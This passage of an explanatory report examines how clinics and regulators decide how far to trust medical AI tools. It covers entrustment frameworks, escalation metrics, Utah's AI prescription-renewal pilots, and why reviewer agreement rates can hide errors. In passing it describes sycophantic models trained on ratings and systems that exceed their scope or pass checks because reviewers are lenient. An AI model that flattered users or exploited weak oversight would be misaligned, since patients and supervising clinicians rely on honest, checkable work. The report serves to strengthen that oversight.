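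Doctors also respond to feedback, which is largely why the GMC wanted them to collect it. But a doctor gets a few dozen questionnaires every five years, and has reasons to refuse a patient unnecessary antibiotics even if she gets a worse rating for it. A developer can train a model on millions of ratings and change how it treats every user at once.

### Separate ratings and records of behaviour

The obvious remedy is to keep some ratings out of training. A hospital could run its own survey of a random sample of patients and staff and never give the answers to the developer, so the model could not adapt to those particular ones.

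Ratings from new users are a limited safeguard because people's tastes overlap. A model that has learned to flatter one group will probably please another. In OpenAI's small trial, new users also liked the sycophantic version. A hospital should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on similar ratings from anyone, and should include raters who judge something other than how pleasant the answer was. In Nairobi, physicians who had never used the tool judged the notes, and callers asked patients whether they had recovered, without knowing which officers had the tool.

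People's actions can also reveal more than their comments. Even when staff don't fill in a questionnaire, the hospital can record how often clinicians override the system, how much they edit its drafts, and how many patients come back with the same problem.

Someone still has to interpret overrides and repeat visits. In the trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. They judged the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 72%. A hospital that counted every override as a mistake by the tool would have marked a lot of good advice as wrong. Repeat visits can also mislead, since the patients in the first study who got the wrong medicines were less likely to go elsewhere.

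Behavioural measures can become targets too. Penda told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. An officer could improve that figure by treating the patient differently, or by rewording the notes until the alert went away. Korom and colleagues do not report that anyone reworded notes for this purpose, and the physicians' ratings give some reassurance. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended with a green tick. But the colour of the final alert had no clear relation to the rate of errors in choosing tests.

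A hospital can learn more from these records by having clinicians review a random sample of overrides, as the Kenyan panel did with red alerts, and by asking the staff involved why they ignored the advice. It can also do what Penda did and run the tool for some clinicians without showing them its alerts. Penda could see from its records that officers left many alerts unresolved in the first month, but it needed this comparison to learn that showing them the alerts had made almost no difference.

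## Entrustable professional activities

A supervisor can gather evidence about how well a trainee works by watching her, questioning her and surveying her colleagues, but still has to decide what she may do without help. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a specialist in medical education at Utrecht, proposed dividing a profession's work into entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which supervisors could hand over to trainees one at a time. Medical educators have since suggested making similar decisions about AI tools.

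### A unit of work

In *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015) define an EPA as a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can fully entrust to a trainee once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised.

An EPA is a piece of work, whereas competencies and skills belong to the person who does it, as ten Cate and Taylor explain in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*. Removing gall bladders is an EPA. To do it, a surgeon needs several competencies, such as making sound decisions during the operation and discussing with the patient whether surgery is necessary. She also needs skills, such as tying knots, that she will use in many other EPAs.

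The work must also contribute to patient care. As a rough test, ten Cate and Taylor ask whether someone has to check it again. A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and enters it in the record has performed a tiny EPA if nobody checks the reading. A medical student who ranks the possible diagnoses has only done an exercise if a supervisor always reviews the list before anyone acts on it.

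A benchmark task, such as an exam question put to a language model, is even further from an EPA. Whoever wrote the question has already picked out the relevant facts, and no patient depends on the answer. A doctor managing a patient with chest pain has to start before anyone knows which facts matter, and is responsible until the patient goes home or another doctor takes over. A benchmark score can still be part of the evidence for entrusting a model with an EPA, as a written exam score can be for a trainee.

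### What a full description contains

Ten Cate and Taylor recommend describing each EPA in eight parts: its title, its scope and limits, the risks if it goes wrong, the competencies it draws on, the knowledge and experience it requires, the sources of evidence, the supervision level expected at each stage of training, and an expiry date.

The title should read like an item in a job description. "Give or receive a patient handover" is a poor title because it leaves unclear whether a trainee who can only give handovers qualifies. The limits state which situations the permission does not cover. A change of hospital can also matter. An obstetrics resident who handles complicated deliveries alone in a general hospital may need closer supervision for a while after moving to a referral centre, where the patients are much more complex.

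Ten Cate and Taylor added the section on risks because assessors often think about how a bad result would affect the trainee and forget future patients. For cataract surgery, the risks include a detached retina, and anxiety and expense for the patient.

The amount of evidence needed varies by EPA. For most of the smaller EPAs in its clerkships, Utrecht's medical school requires two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions. For colonoscopy, the usual rule was 140 supervised procedures before independence, but ten Cate and Taylor cite a study in which all the trainees reached a 90% success rate only after 500. They want a committee to make the final judgement, because they have seen programmes make worse decisions by just adding up assessments.

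Permission expires because skills fade. Clinicians need to practice some activities every week or month, but can safely go a few years without doing others. A clinician whose permission has lapsed can give up the activity or do it under supervision until colleagues trust her again.

### Supervision levels and everyday decisions

The standard scale has five levels.

| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
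|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Does the work |
| 2 | Carry out the activity | Stays in the room and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Carry out the activity alone | Stays close enough to come quickly |
| 4 | Work unsupervised | Keeps only a distant oversight |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Has handed over the supervision too |

Some programmes use scales with finer steps. The scale in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* includes a step at which the student works without a supervisor in the room, but the supervisor double-checks every finding. An AI system whose drafts a clinician must approve is at about this step.

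Supervisors make trust decisions all day. When a doctor tells a resident to admit a patient and promises to go over the case in the morning, she is making what ten Cate, in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), calls an ad hoc decision, a judgement about that resident, that patient and that night. If the residency programme decides that the resident may always admit such patients alone, the decision is summative. It gives the resident a duty to do the work as well as permission, and it should rest on several sources of evidence.

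With AI, the formal decision often comes before the ad hoc ones. A hospital approves a system for everyone, and each clinician then decides, for each draft, whether to read it carefully or approve it at a glance. The hospital may have no record of these later decisions, although they determine how much supervision the system gets.

### Why supervisors trust a trainee

In *When to trust our learners?* (2018), Duijn, Welink and colleagues asked eight medical and nine veterinary teachers what they would need to know before letting a learner work without direct supervision. The medical teachers began with the example of a lumbar puncture, and the veterinary teachers with a caesarean section on a cow.

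The researchers sorted the answers into five categories. Ability includes knowing when not to do a procedure as well as how to do it. Integrity covers honesty and concern for the patient, and reliability covers consistent, predictable behaviour. A learner with humility knows her limits and asks for help in time. The researchers added the last category, adequate exposure, to cover how often the teacher or others have seen the learner do the task.

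When the medical teachers ranked the answers, they gave the most points to knowing when a procedure is appropriate. They gave none to asking for help in time, although someone in the group had mentioned it, and the veterinary teachers gave it only four. The two groups were too small to settle how much this kind of humility matters, and Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, cite other studies that found it fundamental. They reason that a supervisor can still step in after handing over a task, so the trainee has some responsibility for telling her when to step in.

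They also distinguish trusting someone from betting on them. An investor who expects a company's share price to rise may buy shares even if she does not trust the company. A supervisor who trusts a trainee believes the trainee means well by the patient.

### Entrustment of AI in medical education

Ten Cate also helped apply the idea to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues consider tools used in the education of health professionals, such as software that screens medical school applications. They would judge a tool's trustworthiness for a particular task by its ability (whether it does the task accurately), integrity (whether it is transparent and honest) and benevolence (whether it is aligned with ethical principles). They also propose an entrustment scale for AI. Humility is not one of their three headings, although according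 to the 2024 chapter, also led by Gin, it is what most distinguishes trust in a trainee from trust in general.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proposal with six levels for educational tasks. Level 0 contains tasks that schools should not hand to AI, such as unreviewed decisions about admissions or grades. Level 1 tools do clerical work. Tools at levels 2 to 4 help students study, act as simulated patients, and help teachers write cases and exam questions. Level 5 tools inform serious judgements about students, for example by summarising evidence for a committee.

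A trainee at a higher level gets less supervision, but Patil and colleagues order an AI tool's tasks by how much damage an unreviewed error would do. Level 5 therefore comes with strict safeguards, including local testing and a way for students to appeal. A tool's level does not reflect trust it has earned, so it cannot reach level 5 by doing good clerical work.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with trainees is limited. An AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction, is not accountable for what happens, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates it. They also distinguish trust in the tool from trust in the student who uses it, as does *AI-PACE* (2026), a framework for teaching medical students about AI. Clinicians have to judge AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, and teachers have to judge whether a trainee can do that.

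Both proposals are about education, and neither sets out how to authorise AI to care for patients. Evidence that a tool writes good practice questions is not evidence that it can answer a patient who asks whether to stop taking her tablets.

### An EPA for answering patients' messages

Many clinics let patients send messages through an online portal, and some use language models to draft the replies. The activity to hand over is answering the message. Drafting for approval is an early stage of that activity, and by ten Cate and Taylor's test it is not a true EPA if a clinician checks every draft. Here is an invented example of how a clinic might write the EPA.

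| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Answering routine messages from adult patients |
| Scope | Reading the message and the patient's record, then either replying or passing the message to a clinician. Covers appointments, preparation for tests, normal results that a clinician has already reviewed, and how to take a current medicine as prescribed |
| Limits | No new or worsening symptoms, changes of dose, abnormal results, pregnancy or mental health problems |
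| Risks | Missed emergencies, false reassurance, dangerous omissions, advice based on an out-of-date list of medicines |
| Competencies and knowledge | Clear writing, recognition of urgent symptoms, the clinic's own procedures |
| Evidence | 500 test messages, including 100 that the system should pass on; three months of supervised drafts; clinicians' review of a random sample; reports from nurses and patients |
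| Starting level | A clinician reads and approves every reply |
| Next level | The system sends replies about appointments and test preparation itself. A clinician is on call and reads a random sample the same day |
| Expiry | After six months, or immediately if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its access to records or the guidelines it uses |

The expiry date has a different purpose here. An unchanged model's ability to answer messages does not fade, but its answers can become outdated as new drugs come into use and guidelines change. *SCALES-AI*, a proposal for rating AI tools in emergency medicine education, likewise calls for a new evaluation when the model, its prompt, its reference documents or the guidelines change, or when its behaviour drifts.

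At the starting level, a clinician reads everything, but an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* suggests that this check can fail often. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each faulty draft, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts entirely unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

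If doctors in a real clinic missed errors at the same rate, 13 to 15 of every 20 faulty drafts would reach patients uncorrected. Doctors might be more careful with their own patients, or they might be less careful because errors would probably be rarer than four in 18 and they would get used to approving drafts.

The clinic therefore should not rely on the agreement rate, the share of the system's drafts that clinicians accept, when deciding whether to move to the next level. It would learn more by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to the queue and using software to stop that draft from reaching the patient. This would measure how well the clinicians supervise.

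Edits are also hard to interpret. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much clinicians would have to delete and add, but a clinician may rewrite a greeting and overlook a missing warning. The clinic could classify the errors with the scheme in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), whose 59 codes in five domains cover both clinical inaccuracies and problems of tone.

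An overall quality score can hide the same difference. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages. Two hospital-run systems and Epic, whose software many hospitals use for patient records, generated the replies. The hospital-run systems scored higher, mainly on completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. If promotion depended on the overall score, a system could be promoted largely because its replies sound kind.

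Experience in clinics gives little reason to hurry to the next level. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context. Replies about appointments might do better, but the clinic would have to test them separately.

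### Measuring whether a system asks for help

Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking a trainee, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" A language model can answer this well and then fail to do what it said, since models are poor at predicting their own decisions. So an evaluator has to count how often the system escalates a case to a clinician when it should, and how often it does so unnecessarily.

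missed-escalation rate = messages it wrongly answered itself / all messages that needed a clinician

needless-escalation rate = messages it wrongly passed on / all messages it could have answered

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 50 of them need a clinician. The system passes on 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so it misses 10% of the messages that need a clinician and unnecessarily passes on 10% of the rest. The clinicians read 140 messages instead of 1,000, and five patients who needed a clinician get an automatic reply. A system that passed on every message would miss nobody but save no reading, while one that passed on none would handle 95% of the messages correctly but miss every patient who needed a clinician.

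Google's g-AMIE avoids this trade-off by leaving every decision about the patient's care to a doctor. A clinic that wants to save its doctors' time has to decide how many needless escalations it will accept to prevent a missed one. Let p be the probability that a message needs a clinician, M the cost of a missed escalation and N the cost of a needless one. Passing the message on is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)N, which is the same as

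p > N / (M + N)

If a missed escalation is 99 times as bad as a needless one, the system should escalate any message with more than a 1% chance of needing a clinician. This works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, so that about one in 100 of the messages it rates at 1% needs a clinician.

Clinicians notice needless escalations because they have to read them, but they don't see missed escalations unless someone looks for them. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 860 messages that the system answered has about a 54% chance of containing none of the five missed escalations. The invented EPA therefore also requires a test set with 100 messages that the system should escalate.

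### Neighbouring tasks and staying in scope

Supervisors rely on abilities that the description of an EPA doesn't mention. A resident who explains how to take a blood pressure tablet will usually react if the patient adds that her lips have swollen since she started it. One veterinary teacher in the study by Duijn and colleagues assumed that a learner who was very good at caesareans would manage other abdominal operations, at least to some extent. Case specificity makes such assumptions risky even with people, but shared training gives a supervisor some grounds for them.

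The same inference is harder to justify for a language model. A chatbot in Bean's study responded inconsistently to two very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. A model may well know more medicine outside its assigned task than any resident does, and may be better at spotting the swollen lips, but the clinic should check. It could take messages within the system's scope and add one worrying line to each, such as a mention of chest pain at the end of a question about parking.

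A trainee also has her own reasons to respect the limits of an EPA, including her career and her concern for patients. An AI system has no career to lose, so the clinic has to test whether the system stays within its limits.

A system that can only save a draft has far fewer ways to exceed its scope than one that can run programs and use the internet. The clinic can enforce some limits with ordinary software, such as by blocking the system's access to the prescribing function, but not all of them. If the model misclassifies a new symptom as a routine question, it will answer a message outside its scope, and no technical barrier will stop it.

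Relying on such a system may not count as trust. In the terms of the 2024 chapter by Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, a clinic that hands over work because the measured error rate is low is closer to placing a bet. The clinic can still use an EPA to define the work and the evidence. But a supervisor stops watching a good trainee partly because she believes the trainee cares what happens to the patient. Unless the clinic has similar reason to believe this of the system, it should keep checking samples of the system's work, however good the system's record.

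### Levels of automation

Supervision levels differ from levels of automation, which describe what a system does by design, though the two are easily confused. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts at level 0, with tools that the dentist controls completely. Level 1 includes software that marks features on an X-ray, and a level 2 system recommends a diagnosis or treatment that the dentist must approve. A level 2 system stays at level 2 even after five years of good results. A supervision level applies to one activity in one setting, and a clinic could lower it after a month of poor results without changing the software.

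*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) is closer to entrustment because it ties a system's authority to evidence. People review all the system's output until there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and consistently. The system may then act directly in a few clearly defined situations, still under supervision.

Someone has to decide how much evidence is convincing. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as a system gains autonomy. Utah is running prescription pilots that reduce doctors' review of the AI's decisions in stages.

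## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic could take part in renewing prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first. If the system does well enough, they will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually only a sample. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called this the first programme of its kind to win a state's approval. By October 2026, Utah had similar agreements with four more companies.

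### What the state agrees not to enforce

State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can allow an AI system to prescribe by signing a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against one company for one use of AI. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign, which for medicine usually means the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice and can end it at any time for any reason.

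Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, although the published copy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The division promised not to act against the company for renewing prescriptions without a licence, and relaxed some of its telehealth rules. For instance, Doctronic's AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, as a telehealth provider normally would.

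The agreement also protects physicians from discipline by the division for relying on the AI, if they only served as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. Every renewal is issued under a licensed physician's name, but in the later phases that physician may not have seen the request. The office states on its FAQ page that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this protection.

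Patients can still sue. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. So the company could lose money as well as its permission to operate, but the doctor whose name is on the prescription faces less risk from the licensing authorities than a doctor who renewed it personally.

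### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of amlodipine, a blood pressure tablet. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website, verifies her identity and photographs the bottle. The system reads the label and looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If those records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

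The AI then asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed any side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. When the pilot began, this cost $4.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It has to pass the case to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing complications. The woman can ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of refills, she has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

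The signed agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including blood pressure tablets, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes warfarin and lithium, which need frequent blood tests. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

### The three phases

In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all its decisions afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and there is also a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. On the supervision scale for trainees, the phases move roughly from double-checking everything to distant oversight.

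During the first two phases, the reviewers have to judge whether the patient should get the drug and whether the AI took an accurate medication history, screened properly for interactions and reasoned well about the patient's symptoms. They could learn a good deal about why the system makes mistakes. But once phase two begins, a patient may already be taking the drug by the time a doctor finds a mistake. The state has told the licensing board that the review will follow soon after the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

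Part 3C of the company's proposal, which is included in the agreement, lists the measures for each phase. Phase one measures the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

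None of these measures has a pass mark. According to the office's FAQ page, pilots ordinarily must reach a numeric agreement rate to advance, and missing a benchmark stops them. Doctronic's published agreement contains no such number, so outsiders cannot tell in advance what result would stop the pilot. The company still needs the office's approval to leave phase one.

Sources also differ on how many cases doctors must review first. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported it as the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* also described a count for each drug class.

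According to the FAQ page, each medication group in the pilot now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Before the office changed the contract, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The page does not give the date of the change.

Under the old rule, Doctronic could have reached 250 prescriptions mostly with blood pressure and cholesterol tablets, then started renewing blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval. If the new groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next stage.

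Some of the classes are still very broad. The one for inflammation and pain includes hay fever tablets, asthma inhalers, ibuprofen and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. A doctor who has reviewed 250 renewals of hay fever tablets has learned very little about how the system handles prednisone.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

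Here is what those percentages mean for 100 typical requests, rounded to whole numbers.

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72 requests) | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate (28 requests) | 19 | 9 (thought it overly cautious) |

Overall, the doctors agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. If they would have renewed the nine prescriptions that the AI escalated too cautiously, a program that approved every request would have agreed with them about three-quarters of the time. The AI did better than that, but by less than one might expect from the 91% figure.

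The six renewals that doctors questioned are the main safety concern. In phase one, the patient waits while the doctor gets the missing information. In phase three, all six prescriptions would go to the pharmacy, probably without anyone reviewing them.

The harm this would do depends on what was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and placed none above "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

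The office had no robust evidence of benefit at that point, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages, and some pharmacists found it convenient.

The agreement requires the reviewers to have a Utah licence but doesn't require them to be independent of Doctronic. It asks the company to report trends that its "in-house licensed physicians" notice, so at least some of the doctors who monitor the AI system work for the company that sells it. The office says it verifies the key figures in the company's monthly reports.

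In its proposal, Doctronic had cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched in 81%, so treatment plans could evidently count as matching even when the diagnoses differed. The pilot's 91% is lower, but it was measured on prescription renewals, so it is more useful for decisions about them.

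In early July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The agreement's 12 months ended in late October. On its FAQ page at that time, the office announced neither an extension nor the start of phase two, and said it still had to decide whether to continue.

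### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. "We were essentially told: 'Yes this is going on,'" its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately.

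The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement. Someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, consider whether the dose is still right and make sure the drug is still working. Patients who keep refilling a prescription without these checks may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. The board also objected that the state had not asked it to review the proposal.

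The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals, but complained that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

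The state's answer reasonably defends phase one. If a doctor checks every request properly, the patient gets roughly the protection the board wants. But the board objected to renewals without a doctor's assessment, which the pilot is designed to lead to. Data from phase one can show how often doctors intervene, but not what happens to patients once doctors stop checking every request.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed one of the clinical concerns in more detail. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows what the pharmacy dispensed, but a health record may also show failing kidneys, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office conceded that this information matters most for long-term illnesses,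 which are the ones Doctronic handles.

The office nevertheless decided against making the record compulsory. Doctors often renew prescriptions in batches, with little attention to recent test results. Utah also lets pharmacists give emergency refills without a doctor's permission, and about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider whose records Doctronic could obtain. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask why if they decline.

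The memorandum's case rests partly on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum calls kidney tests relevant. The office also proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients on chlorthalidone, another drug on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. These precautions are sensible, but they suggest that some drugs on the original list needed closer supervision than the AI provided.

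The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be "held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months' fees. It proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. The office now states on its FAQ page that the agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

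Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had raised similar doubts in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she criticized the contract for leaving Doctronic's accountability for injured patients unclear. The office's later changes address some of this criticism but do not determine how a court would divide the blame among the company, the named doctor and the pharmacist.

Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a company significantly changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. This concern has some basis in the agreement. Doctronic may provide only the services in its proposal, and changes to the proposal need written approval, but the proposal already includes regular updates and "continuous system optimization". The agreement does not require the system to return to phase one after an update.

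Federal law is unsettled too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think this includes Doctronic. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. When the pilot launched, the FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview.

### Legion, Nolla and the October expansion

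Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for patients already taking them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI is not allowed to renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Nolla Health's AI goes further, because it can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. It may prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

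| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | One doctor, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | One doctor, for the first 250 requests | Two doctors, for every prescription |
| Requirement for the next phase | The office's approval; no published pass mark | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
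| Review afterwards | Every decision, for the next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of this. Nolla's lower pass mark seems reasonable because two competent doctors can easily prefer different acne creams, and the wrong cream is unlikely to do serious harm, even though starting a treatment is usually riskier than continuing one.

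Nolla's second requirement is probably more important. A hard stop is a fixed rule, such as never treating a pregnant patient, so a reviewer can usually tell for certain whether the system broke it. An agreement rate alone would count a prescription for a pregnant woman the same as a disagreement about which cream to use.

The state also has a clearer procedure for returning Nolla to full supervision. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic step, although the office could impose one or end the pilot.

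Nolla's pilot was one of three that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the other two. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use women's answers to a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes for pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans. In the first phase, licensed clinicians will review the work of both systems before it reaches patients. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that the new pilots could eventually deliver care plans and medicines without human review.

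The state also changed how it supervises the programme. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. Both will test AI tools and report their findings. Outside evaluators approved by the office will examine new proposals. Technical auditors and academic health organisations will also read de-identified decision logs and try to get past the systems' safeguards. The licensing board now has a working group that sees proposals before the state approves them, so the state has accepted at least part of the board's complaint.

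### What agreement with a reviewer proves

Doctronic's reviewers agreed with renewals on the basis of information the AI had gathered. Suppose a man who takes metformin has developed kidney disease since his last prescription. The AI asks whether anything has changed, and he says no, because nobody has explained his test results to him. Surescripts shows only that he collects his tablets on time. The AI recommends a renewal, the doctor reads the same answers and agrees, and the case counts as a success. A second doctor would not help, because she would read the same answers.

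Reviewers may also miss errors that are in front of them. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions to which the reviewer objects. Then

agreement rate = 1 − [ec + (1 − e)f]

Suppose 6% of a system's decisions are wrong and the reviewers never object to a correct one. Reviewers who caught every error would agree with the system 94% of the time. Reviewers who caught only 30% of the errors, about the rate in the earlier experiment with drafted patient messages, would agree 98.2% of the time. The system would then meet Legion's first threshold only because its reviewers missed most of its errors.

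A company that has to reach a pass mark therefore benefits from lenient reviewers, and it may be the one paying them. There is no evidence that any of the Utah companies has taken advantage of this. Doctronic's doctors asked for more information in 9% of the renewals it recommended, which suggests that they were reading the cases. If so, their 91% approval rate may be better evidence than a 99% rate from doctors who approve cases at a glance.

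Disagreements are ambiguous as well. When a doctor calls an escalation overly cautious, the AI may have escalated unnecessarily, or the doctor may be used to renewing prescriptions without the blood test that the AI called for. A reviewer could apply the standard in the board's letter, which describes how a careful doctor renews a prescription, or the one in the office's memorandum, which describes how busy clinics often do it. The agreement rate would not show which standard the reviewer used.

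Utah could get better evidence from the same pilots without many more reviewers. Doctors could record their own decisions before seeing the AI's, which would make it harder for them to defer to the AI. For Nolla, the two doctors could do this separately, and how often they disagree with each other would give some idea of how much agreement to expect from the AI. As with message drafts, the office could also plant test cases with invented patients whose requests should be refused.

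Finding errors that the AI and the doctor both miss requires information that neither had. An independent clinic could contact a random sample of patients after their renewals, obtain their full records and do any overdue blood tests. It could do the same for similar patients who renewed in the usual way. If the clinic found untreated kidney disease equally often in both groups, that would support the office's argument that Doctronic is no worse than existing practice, though the board could fairly reply that existing practice needs to improve.

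## Hospital credentialing, privileging and ongoing review

A medical licence allows a surgeon to operate, but each American hospital decides whether she may operate there and which procedures she may perform. Hospitals now have to make similar decisions about AI tools, usually without a licence to start from.

### How a hospital takes on a surgeon

Suppose a bowel surgeon applies to join a hospital. During credentialing, the staff check her licence, training and certificates with the bodies that issued them, because she could have forged her copies. They also ask other surgeons for references and query the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

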